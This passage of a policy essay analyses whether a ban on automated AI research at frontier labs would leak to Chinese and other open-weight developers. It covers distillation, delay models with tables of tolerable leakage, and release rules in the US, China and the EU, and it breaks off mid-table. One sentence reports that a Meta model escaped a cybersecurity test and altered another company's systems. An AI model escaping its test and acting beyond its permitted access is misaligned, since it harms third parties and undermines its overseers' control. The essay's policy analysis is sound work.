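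The investor Kevin Xu expects that, if it did happen, the setback would be temporary. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he argues that independent labs would suffer most, while large technology companies have plenty of data of their own. The Zyphra researcher thinks that Chinese companies could replace Claude with human experts, though they would be slower and more expensive. American labs already spend heavily on people who solve problems and write down their reasoning, and China has no shortage of such people.

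Epoch AI estimates, on evidence it admits is patchy, that distillation might let a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute. Moonshot says that its design changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of three, losing it would set Moonshot back by roughly 1.2 generations of such improvements (ln 3 / ln 2.5), or a little over a year. Losing the teacher models would therefore delay the developer, which would then resume its progress from a lower starting point. More chips would shorten the delay.

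### Borrowed ideas and original ones

A company that stops distilling is still a follower if its main ideas come from elsewhere. For example, DeepSeek trained one version of R1 without example reasoning, so it didn't need OpenAI's data for that version. But OpenAI had already shown that the approach was worth pursuing by releasing o1, the first reasoning model. Several other companies had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which more runners seriously attempted once someone had done it.

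Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to compete: innovating, copying innovations and learning from stronger models. Only innovating can take a developer past the frontier. Epoch AI notes that modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google, and doubts that companies with less compute will find new ideas faster. If those labs stopped, other developers would lose their best source of evidence about what works at scale. Unlike losing stronger models to learn from, this could slow them for as long as the ban lasted.

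But Chinese developers have also produced important ideas of their own. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model stores in memory about earlier text, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average, so the developer doesn't need a second network to predict what score to expect. Moonshot built K3 around Kimi Delta Attention, a more efficient way of handling long text, and a new method of passing information between layers.

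Moonshot's design also shows that some ideas come from outside rich labs. Interconnects traces related designs to Gated Delta Networks, a largely academic line of work from late 2024 that built on an earlier architecture called Mamba. Alibaba's latest Qwen models use a related architecture. A ban that exempted universities would preserve this source of ideas, though someone would still have to find out which ones work in very large models.

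Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They wouldn't need to do that if they could simply copy the leaders. Some of those experiments are probably attempts to reproduce other labs' results, but they also give the companies the staff and methods for original work.

Prominent US developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026). Since each side learns from the other, a freeze on one would probably slow the other somewhat. But this mutual learning makes it hard to believe that Chinese labs only copy.

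### Chips and self-improvement

Chinese developers' biggest handicap is compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. When Lambert visited Moonshot, he joked that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents, and the Moonshot researchers were shocked. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after K3's debut because it couldn't serve more users.

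These shortages would slow an independent developer after a ban, but they wouldn't stop it from overtaking frontier labs that had stopped improving their models. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Even if it is, that might matter little under a ban that covered only frontier labs, because much of the Americans' advantage is their ability to improve faster. Epoch AI expects frontier labs to use their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap further, but a ban on automated research would prevent this.

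Chinese developers would also have reason to automate research themselves. Lambert thinks most of them share Anthropic and OpenAI's basic aim of building the most capable AI possible. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's Apsara conference in September 2025 that the last stage on the way to superintelligence would be "self-iteration", in which AI improves itself.

Alibaba has begun to act on its stated ambition, which would be only weak evidence by itself. Anthropic says that the company used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure, build environments for reinforcement learning and advance research on model architecture. This is a partial form of automated AI research. One of the most ambitious open developers was therefore relying on an American model for help with research as well as for outputs to train on. Alibaba could switch to Kimi or its own Qwen, though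 its work would probably slow somewhat.

So *q* is probably well above 0 but below 1 for the leading Chinese companies, though the evidence doesn't support a precise number. They can train large models, run reinforcement learning and invent useful architectures, but they have benefited from better teacher models and from knowing which research directions had worked.

### Why companies give weights away

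Open-weight developers might keep improving their models but stop releasing the weights. Lambert thinks Chinese companies originally published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from programmers in the San Francisco Bay Area who might otherwise have ignored them.

A lab can publish its weights and still earn revenue. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to K3 while other companies host it. Those hosts use their own chips, so the model reaches many customers Moonshot couldn't serve. Cheap open models have also found a large market. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI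 models.

Some of these motives would weaken if the leading American labs stopped. A company with the second-best model has a good reason to give it away, because customers who want the best will buy from someone else. If Moonshot had the best model in the world, it could charge a lot for exclusive access. Alibaba has long kept its largest models closed. Meta promoted open weights in 2024, later reportedly planned to keep its next generation closed, and then released an open model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026.

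Companies would still have other motives to release open models. Moonshot would still be short of chips to serve its customers, and Beijing publicly supports open releases. Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models partly because widely used AI creates demand for its chips, and that doesn't depend on who leads. Most likely, some companies would keep publishing, but the best model would be open less reliably. That would be bad for small groups that depend on downloads but would make no difference to Moonshot's own researchers, who would have the weights either way.

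### Whether open weights slow AI down

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". He argues that if customers can get a nearly equivalent model for much less, closed labs have to cut their prices and have less profit to spend on the next model. Investors would also expect smaller returns, making it harder for the labs to raise money for data centres.

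Lambert, who builds open models, agrees that they reduce investment at the frontier, but doubts they reduce it enough to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming some of the world's most valuable companies. He thinks somewhat slower progress at the frontier would be good for society because it would leave more time to deal with new capabilities. He also argues that open models speed up the spread of existing AI through the economy, since businesses can afford to adapt them to specialised work.

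The argument that open models slow the frontier by discouraging labs there from investing is weaker under a ban that covers only those labs, because the ban would already restrain them. Their customers might also move to Chinese models as those caught up. That would give Moonshot and its rivals more money for research, so open weights could speed up developers outside the ban.

### Who would train the next open model

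Whether open models would keep improving depends on which labs the ban covers. The simplest assumption is that each version of the ban stops the labs it covers from training stronger models, which goes further than banning automated research.

Premise 4 is strongest if the ban covers only American labs. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba would train the next open model, with the same staff and chips as now. They could keep learning from each other's models, and from existing American models if those stayed on sale. At their recent pace, they would match the American labs' last models within months. After that, they would have no stronger model to learn from, so progress would probably slow for a while, but they already have everything they need to continue. If the law named only the leading labs, other American companies, such as Amazon, Nvidia or Thinking Machines, might contribute too.

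**A ban on American and Chinese labs.** Existing weights matter because, without them, a company elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, would have to train the next large open model from scratch with far less compute. Thinking Machines' experience suggests how hard that would be. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, it pre-trained its first model, Inkling, itself but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning. Even with that help and access to American capital, Inkling was much less capable than Kimi K3. Scher and colleagues' estimate that the next closest actor would need a couple of years to catch up seems reasonable if that actor had no existing weights to build on.

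Realistically, the ban would leave existing weights in circulation, because nobody can recall a download. A start-up, university or covert state project could begin with Kimi K3.1 Pro and skip pre-training. K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both came from further post-training alone, so there is clearly room to improve a finished model. The outsider could also use the downloaded model to train another, with access to the full output probabilities that closed providers hide.

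The next open model would therefore probably be a modified Kimi. It would improve most at skills that a program can check, such as coding. Most small groups could not afford reinforcement learning on such a large model. Eventually, further gains would require a better base model, which would take a large pre-training run. There might also be fewer open releases to build on. Moonshot publishes its weights to attract customers, but a covert project would have strong reasons to keep its improvements secret. Each project might then have to repeat much of the others' work.

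## How much leakage makes a ban ineffective

Leakage is any progress that outsiders make during a ban. Premise 5 of the argument against a frontier-only ban is that this leakage would defeat the ban's purpose. But people want a ban for different reasons, and it could achieve some of their aims despite a lot of leakage.

### Three aims

A government might ban automated research to prevent a dangerous capability permanently, to delay it, or to keep the most capable AI projects under oversight. Suppose the ban leaves the frontier labs improving their models by hand at a third of the old pace, while outsiders continue at a tenth of it. The ban would not prevent the capability, because outsiders who keep advancing, however slowly, will eventually reach it. It could still delay them substantially, since progress that used to take two years would take them twenty. It would also preserve oversight,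 because the labs that regulators can inspect would stay ahead.

Oversight would be much easier to defeat if the ban completely stopped the labs' progress. Once outsiders made up the lag, they would soon pass the labs. The most capable project would then have no oversight, even if the dangerous capability was still decades away. A stricter ban can therefore delay that capability for longer while making oversight less effective.

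*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a leading country and a follower. In the model, a leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the main scenario, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full pace, so the leader could stay ahead with less than 1% of its computing power on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed.

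None of the four proposals described earlier aims at permanent prevention. Scher and colleagues, who want the strictest limits, would lift them once certain conditions held, such as alignment researchers having a several-year record of solving problems. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. To refute these plans, a critic therefore has to show that a ban would leak too fast, not just that it would leak.

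### A simple model of the delay

Let *D* be the distance from the frozen frontier to the dangerous capability, measured in months of progress at the pre-ban pace. Let *L* be the number of months that open models need to reach the frozen frontier, and *s* the fraction of the old pace that outsiders manage after that. They reach the dangerous capability after

*L* + *D* / *s*

months. This is the previous section's formula for a developer's lead, rearranged, with *s* in place of *q* because it now covers any outsider.

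If *D* = 24 and *L* = 6, outsiders need 6 + 240 = 246 months, or more than 20 years, when *s* is 0.1, and 6 + 48 = 54 months when *s* is 0.5. The labs would have needed 24 months without a ban, so the ban adds a delay of 222 months in the first case and 30 in the second.

If outsiders continue at the full pre-ban pace, the ban gains exactly *L*, or six months. Scher and colleagues expect about the same gain from a pause by the United States alone. They add that nobody knows *D*, the distance from the current frontier to superintelligence.

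*L* has little effect on the total unless *s* is close to 1. Raising *L* from three months to nine adds six months to the total, while lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.1 adds 192 months. Much of the public argument is still about *L*, which analysts can measure.

*s* is much harder to estimate. One approach is to base it on growth in computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. If that's right, *s* would be 0.5 for outsiders whose computing power grew half as fast as the labs' had. The model assumes no software-only feedback loop, so it fits a constant *s* better than a rising one.

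Gan's scenario gives a lower *s*, about 0.13, and a longer *L*. His follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It progresses mostly by copying, which slows as less is left to copy. With those values and a *D* of 24, outsiders would need about 195 months.

That number is sensitive to the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lead and the catch-up time, because Gan infers the follower's own pace from them. In a simpler version of his model, without acceleration, if catching up takes 12 months and the original lead was four months, the follower makes only 6% of its progress by itself, and outsiders would need about 34 years. If the lead was eight months, the follower makes 42% of its progress by itself, and outsiders would need less than six years.

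### What happens if outsiders speed up

A constant *s* is a strange assumption for people who are automating their research, since each better model should help them build the next. In Gan's scenario, research becomes ten times as productive between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human scientists. Suppose outsiders' pace rises tenfold in the same way as they cover the distance *D*. If *x* is the progress they have made past the frozen frontier, in months at the old pace, then

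*s* = *s*₀ × 10^(*x*/*D*),

and the total time falls to about *L* + 0.39 × *D* / *s*₀, where *s*₀ is their pace when they reach the frontier.

Outsiders may also get more chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The table shows the number of months until someone reaches the dangerous capability, with *D* = 24 and *L* = 6. In the last row, the extra chips count only from when outsiders reach the frozen frontier. In the "no ban" column, the frontier labs get the same acceleration.

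| Change in pace | No ban | *s* starts at 0.5 | *s* starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 54 | 246 |
| Rises tenfold with capability | 9 | 25 | 100 |
| Rises tenfold, and research capacity doubles every year | 7.5 | 19 | 38 |

With acceleration from both sources, outsiders who start at a tenth of the old pace arrive in a little over three years instead of twenty. The ban still gains about 31 months, down from 222, because the labs would have accelerated too. Starting at 0.1 instead of 0.5 also adds much less time, 19 months in the last row compared with 16 years in the first.

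The last row is most plausible under a frontier-only ban, which wouldn't stop outsiders from buying chips. Even then, it may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that outsiders can turn better models into faster research as effectively as a frontier lab can. The earlier evidence on experiment compute gives some reason to doubt that.

Progress could also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2. At the usual threefold improvement a year, that one idea equals nearly two years of algorithmic progress. A similar jump could use up most of a *D* of 24 with little warning, even if outsiders had made slow progress until then.

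### How much leakage each plan could survive

The model also gives the fastest pace that a plan can tolerate. To gain *B* months compared with no ban, outsiders' pace must satisfy

*s* ≤ *D* / (*D* + *B* − *L*).

The table applies this to delays people have asked for, again with *D* = 24 and *L* = 6. The last column gives the highest starting pace, assuming the pace then rises tenfold without extra chips.

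| Delay wanted | Who or what needs it | Highest constant *s* | Highest starting *s* if it rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Amodei, low end | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 2 years | Amodei, high end | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 3 years | A software-repair programme that IFP proposes | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 10 years | AI Futures Project's Plan A | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 20 years | Scher and colleagues, who speak of decades | 0.09 | 0.04 |

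If a ban covered only American labs, the leading Chinese companies would probably sustain a substantial share of the pre-ban pace. Such a ban could plausibly delay the dangerous capability by Amodei's one or two years, but almost certainly not by ten, unless that capability is much more than 24 months away.

The only published guess about how far research would fall is Scher's. In June 2026 he wrote that total effort on frontier AI research might drop to 1–10% of its level before an agreement, a figure he calls informal and speculative. His guess is for a much broader measure than a frontier-only ban. Governments would make certain research a crime, perhaps with prison sentences, and enforce the law credibly, so most people would obey and investors would pull out. A frontier-only ban would do none of this to outsiders, and their effort might even grow as money and researchers moved to them.

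Scher's figure measures effort rather than speed, so it isn't a value for *s* either. If quadrupling effort only doubles the pace, as Gan assumes for computing power, then cutting effort to 1–10% would cut the pace to 10–32%. A ten-year delay would require effort to fall below about 3%. The pace could fall further if the best researchers quit and the rest stopped sharing results. But Scher notes that once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only computing power. Human researchers' willingness to break the law would then matter much less.

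### Kimi K3 and the fear of losing the race

The best-known political version of the leakage argument comes from David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology. The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, he warned that America was "tying itself in knots" while a Chinese model scored near the frontier. If Americans slowed themselves down, he said, "the rest of the world won't play by our rules", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*. He was criticising bans on new data centres and proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. Fortune reports that he also blamed the guardrails on American models. His reasoning applies to a ban on automated research too, though he was not discussing one.

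The argument works against a ban meant to prevent automated AI research permanently, because American rules can't stop Moonshot from training a model. Kimi K3 is weak evidence against a ban meant only to delay it. The model shows that *L* is short, but gives little indication of how fast Moonshot would advance without stronger American models to learn from. It also doesn't show that regulation had held America back. Gary Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, accepts that China is closing the gap but denies that too much regulation is the reason.

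Sacks, however, cares more about who gets a capability first than about when it arrives. In June he put the American lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. On this view, a ban that delayed superintelligence by ten years would still fail if a Chinese company took the lead after one year. This makes his argument strongest against the oversight aim, because American regulators could not oversee a project in Beijing.

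Many people who disagree with Sacks about regulation share this fear. Lawfare quotes Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, as warning that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Anthropic supports pacing but also argues that democracies must lead in AI and not squander their advantage. These two positions are consistent only if the pacing is mild enough to preserve the lead or China slows down too.

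The case for building superintelligence first also depends on how dangerous it would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to question the assumption that pausing is against a state's own interest. A country that expects to lose control of superintelligence gains nothing by building it first. It still has reason to fear someone else building it, but racing doesn't remove that danger.

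### What the extra time could buy

People who want delay usually reply that even a temporary lead helps if someone uses it well. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said AI development may need pacing to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. For example, defenders could find and fix software flaws before attackers had models good enough to exploit them.

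In August, IFP estimated that Chinese and open-weight models were about eight months behind the frontier. It expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking results suggest that this forecast was about right. One of IFP's main proposals, Operation Patchlight, would use AI to repair widely used open-source software over three years. A delay of *L* alone would end long before those repairs were finished. IFP also proposes having AI rewrite insecure code in a safer programming language by 2030.

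Time is probably even more valuable for defence against biological attacks. IFP argues that AI helps attackers more, because they mainly lack information, while defenders need factories, stockpiles and detection networks. AI is much better at answering questions about a virus than at speeding up the building of those defences. Scher and colleagues support such defences but don't think they are enough, because they expect advanced AI to produce at least one catastrophic technology that defenders can't counter. In that case, a short delay would only postpone the problem.

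The time can also be used for safety research, but leakage creates a problem that the delay model leaves out. Safer models at Anthropic or OpenAI don't make an outsider's model safe. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 29% if the leader pauses for a year to work on safety. But this assumes that whoever first builds AI better than top human scientists ends the danger from the other side, perhaps by intervening against it. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes its own development, the same pause only lowers the risk from 99% to 94%.

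If safety research leaks too, and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the second figure falls from 94% to 47%. These percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, and Gan took some of the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements. The drop still suggests that labs under a ban should publish their safety methods, even if they keep secret the research that makes models more capable.

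### Penalising the cautious

A frontier-only ban restricts the companies that governments can most easily see, including the labs that publish risk reports and admit outside evaluators. It leaves a less careful rival just below the frontier unrestricted. IFP says good policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, and it warns that enforcing limits only in the United States could handicap American firms against Chinese ones. Axios reports that lab employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter said no lab could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

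This is partly a complaint about fairness, and unfairness alone wouldn't make a ban ineffective. The problem is more serious if the ban itself adds to the leakage by strengthening the outsiders. Customers who want the newest model would move to them, followed by investors and some of the labs' researchers. If that raised *s* from 0.3 to 0.5, outsiders would need 54 months instead of 86.

Besides the lost time, a rule that restrains only the leading lab could raise the overall risk of catastrophe. Gan tests a rule that makes a lab do its research with models from some months earlier, which resembles Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait. Counting only the leader, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With an unrestrained follower, it raises the global chance from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, which lets a less careful follower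 catch up at the most dangerous stage.

But the result depends on the rule. In the same scenario, with the follower still racing, limiting capability research to 5% of the leader's compute and raising safety research to 25% cuts the global risk to 41%. This spreads the slowdown more evenly, and much of the benefit comes from the extra safety work. The objection is therefore a good reason to design a ban carefully, but it doesn't show that restraining the leader always backfires.

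### Lifting a ban before outsiders catch up

Instead of broadening a leaky ban or dropping it, governments could impose it for a limited time and lift it before outsiders got too close. A temporary ban wouldn't prevent automated AI research permanently but could briefly delay it, and would let the overseen labs keep or regain their lead.

Companies would keep building data centres during the pause, so the labs would restart with more chips than they had when they stopped. The extra chips would help them stay ahead, but would also let them make up some of the lost time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper by Gan, gives a formula for this catch-up. If research capacity doubles every year, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month run-up to AI better than top scientists delays that AI by only about five months.

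In that paper's scenario, a 12-month pause lowers the total risk if it begins in roughly the first year of the run-up, and raises it if it begins later. This is because a late pause adds a year with a model that is already dangerous.

The labs could recover even after being overtaken. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower keeps working. The follower passes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6, because its research is much faster once it resumes. A follower with as many chips as the leader would be much harder to beat. Starting six months behind, it would catch a stopped leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, so a government would have to notice and lift the ban much sooner.

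## Restricting which models are built and released

A government that finds a frontier-only ban too easy to get around can try to limit which models are available to people the ban doesn't cover. A release rule would stop developers from publishing the weights of models that are good at AI research. A stricter rule would stop them from training such models. No major government does either, and the 2026 debate over open weights has been much more about hacking, bioweapons and competition with China than about automated research.

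### What a release rule can reach

A release rule only affects future models, since nobody can recall a download. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive and take about three hours to copy over a gigabit connection. Licence terms also do little to control how people use a downloaded model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

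The starting date therefore matters a lot. If governments adopted a release rule in December 2027 instead of December 2026, Mozilla's doubling times of 5.5 and 3.9 months imply that the best model already in circulation could handle tasks roughly 4.5 to 8.5 times as long.

Ending open releases would hurt small groups but not Moonshot's own researchers. A covert state project could steal weights, and Scher doubts that corporate security would stop a well-resourced state. In the earlier delay model, a release rule lowers *s* for outsiders who depend on downloads but not for established developers, who are probably the fastest outsiders under a ban on American labs.

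A government could also try to restrict copies of models that are already public. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that this is less futile than people assume, because most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. He compares the objection that only bad actors would still have the models to the slogan that only outlaws would have guns if guns were banned, and many countries have banned guns despite that argument.

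This would probably keep a banned model away from ordinary businesses. It would do much less to stop the people this argument is about, who need only one copy and have already decided to ignore an agreement. The rule on servers is more useful than the rule on downloads, since a group without 24 H100s of its own has to rent them to run Kimi K3. MacCarthy also concedes that American law can't easily reach servers and companies abroad, and he proposes cooperating with China to address that.

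### American policy

The United States briefly had an export rule on model weights, but it did not cover open ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that required licences to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted any model whose developer had published the weights, because officials judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have reason to steal a model worse than one they could download for free. Open models are about three months behind closed ones, so the second exemption would now cover most closed models more than a few months old.

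The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Officials objected mainly to its limits on chip exports.

Kimi K3 renewed discussion of restricting Chinese models in July 2026. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying Axios, reports that officials considered limits on government purchasing, security warnings, and adding companies to the Entity List, which would have cut Americans off from those companies' technology unless they had a licence. *Red Lines* (2026), published in June by the Center for a New American Security, had already made a security case for such measures. It counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and argues that the Communist Party treats those systems as tools of political control and economic dominance.

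These measures would all make it harder for Americans to use Chinese models, but none would stop Moonshot from publishing its next model or a group in a third country from downloading it.

On 4 August, however, the White House showed companies the details of a plan for reviewing models before release that left out open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Under an executive order from June, the government can ask for access to certain models up to 30 days before release. The review is voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Xinhua, China's state news agency, adds that the framework applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, and that officials might review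 an open model later if its capabilities jumped.

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Two proposals were before Congress, but neither had become law. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A clause in the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Pentagon and would also cover derivatives, meaning models made from a listed one by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. The administration's next big step, in November, was a set of new limits on renting American chips remotely, described in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

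A rule restricting model releases would also need something like the derivatives clause used in procurement. If the rule covered Kimi K3.1 Pro but not a fine-tuned copy under another name, it would be easy to evade. But a regulator would have to prove that the copy came from a covered model, which gets harder the more someone has trained it.

### The open-weights letter and its critics

The industry makes its case in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July. Nvidia's copy has 25 signatories, and Microsoft's longer list adds OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies.

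The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and hospitals build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, and that customers who hold the weights can't get locked into one provider. They accept that developers can't control weights once they are released, but argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find flaws that one company would miss. They add that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". They ask the government to provide more computing power for researchers and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

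*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) points out that most of these companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit, which builds products on other companies' models, wants cheaper ones. OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models a company can offer. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, and the economic ones seem basically right.

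The security argument for open weights doesn't apply well to automated research. A defender can use an open model to find and patch software flaws before an attacker exploits them, but no patch can stop someone else's research pipeline from producing a stronger model. The closest equivalent to a defence is safety research, which open weights help because academics need a model's weights to study its internals. But many open models are already good enough to study, so safety research is a weaker reason to publish every new one.

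Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei says that the company has never advocated a ban on open weights and calls bans on Chinese models protectionist, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to misuse them. He agrees with much of the letter but doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, particularly in biology. Instead of bans, he proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, with an exemption for weaker models, such as those from academia. He would use the results to judge whether open models pose more risk.

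MacCarthy also wants mandatory reviews that include open models. He agrees that banning open models as a category would be a terrible idea, but he sees publishing weights as a business decision that shouldn't excuse a company from reducing risks. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got out of a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from review under the White House plan. He also argues that exempting open models gives up leverage over China, because Washington could otherwise make passing a safety review a condition of access to the American market.

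The usual objection to reviews is that users can strip out a model's safeguards, sometimes in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can sometimes remove safeguards from closed models too. A better reply, at least for automated research, is that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards removed and block the release if it is too capable.

### Beijing's position

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a release rule that didn't cover China would leave out the developers that matter most. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that China must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing", which some listeners took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks they misread it. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, written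 before large language models existed. Xi went on to talk about keeping AI secure and controllable, and he closed by calling for better measures against loss of control.

Webster concludes that Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. The government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He doesn't expect fear of dissidents to change that, because the state already watches the domestic internet closely and the strongest models can need millions of dollars of hardware. He finds it more plausible that a cyber threat to Chinese interests would trigger a crackdown.

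Others think a crackdown is closer. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the level of cyber and biological risk posed by Anthropic's Mythos, China may decide they are too dangerous to release. Chinese experts have had similar worries for a while. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that a safety framework from the country's leading AI standards body reflects growing concern about the abuse of open models.

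Beijing's actions since then seem closer to Webster's account. On 16 October the government published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would include the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Models above 2 trillion parameters would need an export licence, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would therefore need one.

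But the draft makes an exception for open weights. China's Ministry of Commerce explains in a question-and-answer page, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls, and that companies open-sourcing AI in future would get a licence almost as soon as they applied. A Chinese company would therefore need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's machines, but could get a nearly automatic one to release the same model publicly.

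The filing step could still become important. If the draft takes effect, Beijing could start refusing filings without writing a new law.

### The EU's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from much of its technical documentation requirement if they publish a general-purpose model's weights and architecture under a free and open licence. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of such models, open or closed, have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

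A threshold in FLOP can miss efficient models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3 performed at least as well, but it activates only 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it has to identify the model first.

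A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues note that it applies to both open and closed models and, because nobody can monitor downloaded copies, places more emphasis on what open developers do before release. The Act also lets the Commission order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model this would remove the official copy and leave other copies available.

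### Testing for research ability before release

A rule that restricts only some open-weight models needs a test to decide which ones are too good at AI research. OpenAI ran an early version of such a test in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The company's safety framework tracks the risks of AI self-improvement, biological and chemical weapons, and hacking. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

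According to the model card, OpenAI tested gpt-oss on fixing bugs in real software, reproducing code changes that OpenAI staff had made, and replicating published AI papers. The model fell short of the "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI also fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user could achieve, but didn't do the same for self-improvement.

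Later events suggest that it should have. TTT-Discover, described earlier, trained the same model further and beat the previous best GPU kernels. Writing kernels is a small part of a research engineer's job, so this doesn't mean that gpt-oss had reached "High", but it does show that a model can pass a test and then become considerably more useful for research when someone invents a better way of using it. The developer of a closed model can then test it again and restrict access, but a developer can't recall weights it has already released.

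DeepSeek has come closest to a similar policy among Chinese developers. On 3 December it published rules for its future releases that list self-improvement under loss of control, one of four kinds of risk. The others are cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, and harmful manipulation. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how the company would sort each model into a tier, separately for each risk:

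| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
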